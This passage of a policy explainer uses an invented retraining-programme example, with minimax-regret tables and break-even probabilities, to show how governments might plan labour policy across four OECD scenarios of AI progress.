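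A government could use both kinds of signal. After an early signal, it might begin cheap preparations, such as drafting a law or hiring instructors, and then release larger sums if unemployment rose. Parliament would need to approve the money and legal powers for both steps in advance. Otherwise, a signal would only start a debate that could take a year or more.

### An invented example: how large a retraining programme?

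The country and figures in this example are invented. The government must decide how many retraining places to fund through 2030. Each place costs €10,000, even if nobody fills it. Each displaced worker who stays out of work costs the state €50,000 in benefits and lost taxes.

AI displaces 50,000 workers in Progress Stalls, 100,000 in Progress Slows, 300,000 in Progress Continues and 1 million in Progress Accelerates. In the first three scenarios, everyone who retrains finds a new job. In Progress Accelerates only half do, because AI takes over some of the new jobs as well. The table gives the total cost to the state in billions of euros.

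| Programme | Places | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 48.5 |
| Medium | 300,000 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 45.5 |
| Large | 600,000 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 41 |

In Progress Continues, for example, the small programme costs €1 billion and leaves 200,000 people out of work, who cost another €10 billion.

No programme size is cheapest in every scenario. A government can choose without estimating the probability of each scenario by calculating each programme's regret, which is how much more it costs than the cheapest programme for the same scenario. The government then picks the programme whose largest regret is smallest.

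| Programme | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 0 | 8 | 7.5 | 8 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Large | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

The medium programme wins, though only narrowly. It is never more than €4.5 billion worse than the best choice.

The government can also work out how likely Progress Accelerates would have to be to justify the large programme. Compared with the medium one, the large programme saves €4.5 billion in Progress Accelerates and costs €3 billion more in each of the other scenarios. If p is the probability of Progress Accelerates, the large programme is cheaper on average when:

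4.5p > 3(1 − p), or p > 40%

The relative odds of the other three scenarios don't affect this result, because the difference between the medium and large programmes is €3 billion in all of them. Officials need to judge only whether Progress Accelerates has more or less than a 40% chance. An official who accepted the surveyed economists' 14% chance of rapid progress would choose the medium programme over the large one, but one who shared the AI Futures Project's expectations might well choose the large one.

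Officials need to know much less to use a break-even figure than to make a forecast, and the figure shows which disagreements matter. Two officials who put the chance at 5% and 30% disagree sharply about AI, but both should still prefer the medium programme to the large one. *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, another forum post, calls reasoning from expected values "virtually useless" when uncertainty is this deep. That would be true here if officials had no idea whether the chance was 5% or 80%.

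Choosing by the smallest worst regret has its own weakness, because adding an option that nobody wants can change the answer. Suppose an official adds a programme with 1 million places, which costs €10 billion in the first three scenarios and €35 billion in Progress Accelerates. The worst regret is now €10.5 billion for the medium programme, €6 billion for the large one and €9 billion for the new one. The choice switches from medium to large, although the costs of those two programmes haven't changed. The 40% break-even between them doesn't change either, so it is worth calculating the break-even as well as the worst regret.

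### Paying to keep an option open

The same government could fund the medium programme and spend another €0.5 billion to keep buildings, instructors and a law ready for 300,000 more places. It would open those places, at the usual cost of €3 billion, only if signals agreed in advance showed that AI was accelerating. Because the places would open late, only a third of the people in them would find work.

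This flexible plan costs €3.5 billion in the first three scenarios and €44 billion in Progress Accelerates. Its worst regret is €3 billion, lower than for any of the three fixed programmes. On average, it costs less than the medium programme if the chance of Progress Accelerates is above 25%, and less than the large programme if that chance is below about 45%.

These results depend on the signals working. After a false alarm in Progress Continues, the government would spend €3 billion on places nobody needed, and its regret would be €3.5 billion. If it missed the signals in Progress Accelerates, its regret would be €5 billion, more than if it had chosen the medium programme. The late divergence in the Anthropic Institute's model makes such a miss quite possible.

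In Progress Accelerates, even the large programme leaves 700,000 people out of work, and they account for €35 billion of the €41 billion total. The size of the programme matters much less in this scenario than how the state supports people whom retraining does not help. Korinek and colleagues similarly conclude that large-scale displacement may require changes to how people receive an income.

### When preparation costs too much or does harm

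In the invented country, the medium programme wastes €2 billion if progress stalls or slows. That may be a reasonable price for insurance, but the health, defence, education and energy ministries would all make similar requests. No government can afford to prepare every policy for every scenario, so it has to favour measures that are cheap or worth having anyway.

A government could also concentrate on the worst cases. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios because these are increasingly plausible, could arrive soon and threaten security on a large scale. A government that follows this advice can still consider the full range of scenarios, but it can't spend equal effort on each.

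A wide range of scenarios can also become an excuse for delay, since opponents of almost any measure can point to a scenario in which it isn't needed. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Hadfield-Menell (2025) describes a similar problem with demands for strong evidence before governments regulate. Such demands delayed regulation and protected industry in the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. Hadfield-Menell argues that regulation should first aim to produce evidence about AI's risks. This would be useful in all four scenarios and would improve the signals that a flexible plan depends on.

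The hardest cases are measures that help in one scenario and do harm in another. Training office workers for other office jobs makes sense under modest change. Under extreme change, it would prepare them for occupations where AI has lowered wages by 11.5% and keep them out of those where wages are 34% higher. The kind of training could therefore matter more than the number of training places, but the hypothetical government considered only the number.

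Policies that slow the spread of AI have the opposite problem. Anthropic suggests giving firms incentives to displace workers gradually rather than all at once if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour. If progress stalled, the same incentives would mostly delay the use of helpful but limited tools.

Open-source AI raises a harder problem because governments may be unable to reverse their decision. *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026) presents a draft resolution from a Council of Europe committee that urges governments to support the responsible spread of open-source AI, to raise productivity and workers' incomes. If AI remained close to its present level, open-source models could share the gains more widely at little risk. If progress accelerated, some freely available models might be dangerous, and nobody can recall a model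 once people have downloaded it. A government can experiment more safely with a training course because it can close the course the following year.

The draft also calls for systems to monitor AI's effects on productivity, wages, skills and jobs. Like the hospital measures, these systems would be useful however AI develops, and they cost little compared with the programmes they would help guide.

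### Have governments used the OECD scenarios?

No government appears to have publicly reported testing a policy against the OECD's four scenarios, though some are known to have used similar sets. British departments have stress-tested policies with the UK government's 2023 scenarios, and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted CIGI's one-day exercise in spring 2025.

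Before using the OECD's scenarios, a government would have to replace the outdated starting scores and add assumptions about society like those in the British scenarios.
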